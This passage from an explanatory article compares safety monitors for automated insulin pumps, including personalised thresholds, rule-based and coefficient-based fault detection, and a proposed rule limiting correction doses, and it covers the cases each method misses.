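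The thresholds also have to suit the individual. In three virtual patients, thresholds learned from other people's data missed 21% to 28% of the hazardous samples, while personal ones missed at most 2%. Zhou and colleagues suggest collecting several days of data from each new user and adjusting the thresholds offline. The monitor also relies on an accurate sensor, so it would not have helped someone with a falsely low reading.

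### A mistaken correction on a working pump

The rule-based monitor checks only the controller's commands. In principle, it could also check a dose that the user orders through the pump, but the virtual patients never ordered one, and the existing rules would still allow the nine-unit correction.

The coefficient monitor would miss that correction too. The insulin arrives, the log is accurate and the body responds as usual, so the coefficients don't change. The method can detect a fault that might prompt someone to take too much insulin, but it can't detect when someone takes too much because they misjudged a normal reading.

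| Method | Mistaken correction on a working pump | Insulin held back by a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Controller designed around the user | Covered only if the user model makes the dose likely | Not tested |
| Coefficient monitor | No alarm | Alarm in all ten simulated runs |
| Rule-based monitor | No rule against it | Not tested |

An extra rule that blocks any correction larger than the dose formula gives would prevent the mistaken correction. At 300 mg/dL with nine units still active, the formula gives zero, so the pump would block the dose. The rule turns the calculator's suggestion into a limit, and like the calculator, it depends on an accurate record of insulin on board. If the infusion set had come loose overnight, the pump would block insulin that the person badly needed.

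A coefficient monitor could make the rule safer. If each logged unit of insulin seemed to have much less effect than usual, the pump could stop relying on its record of insulin on board and prompt the user to test for ketones and inspect the infusion set. A fever could trigger the same alarm, but checking would still make sense because illness can also raise ketones. Zhou and colleagues tested one half of this combination and Maity and colleagues tested the other, but neither group tested the two together.
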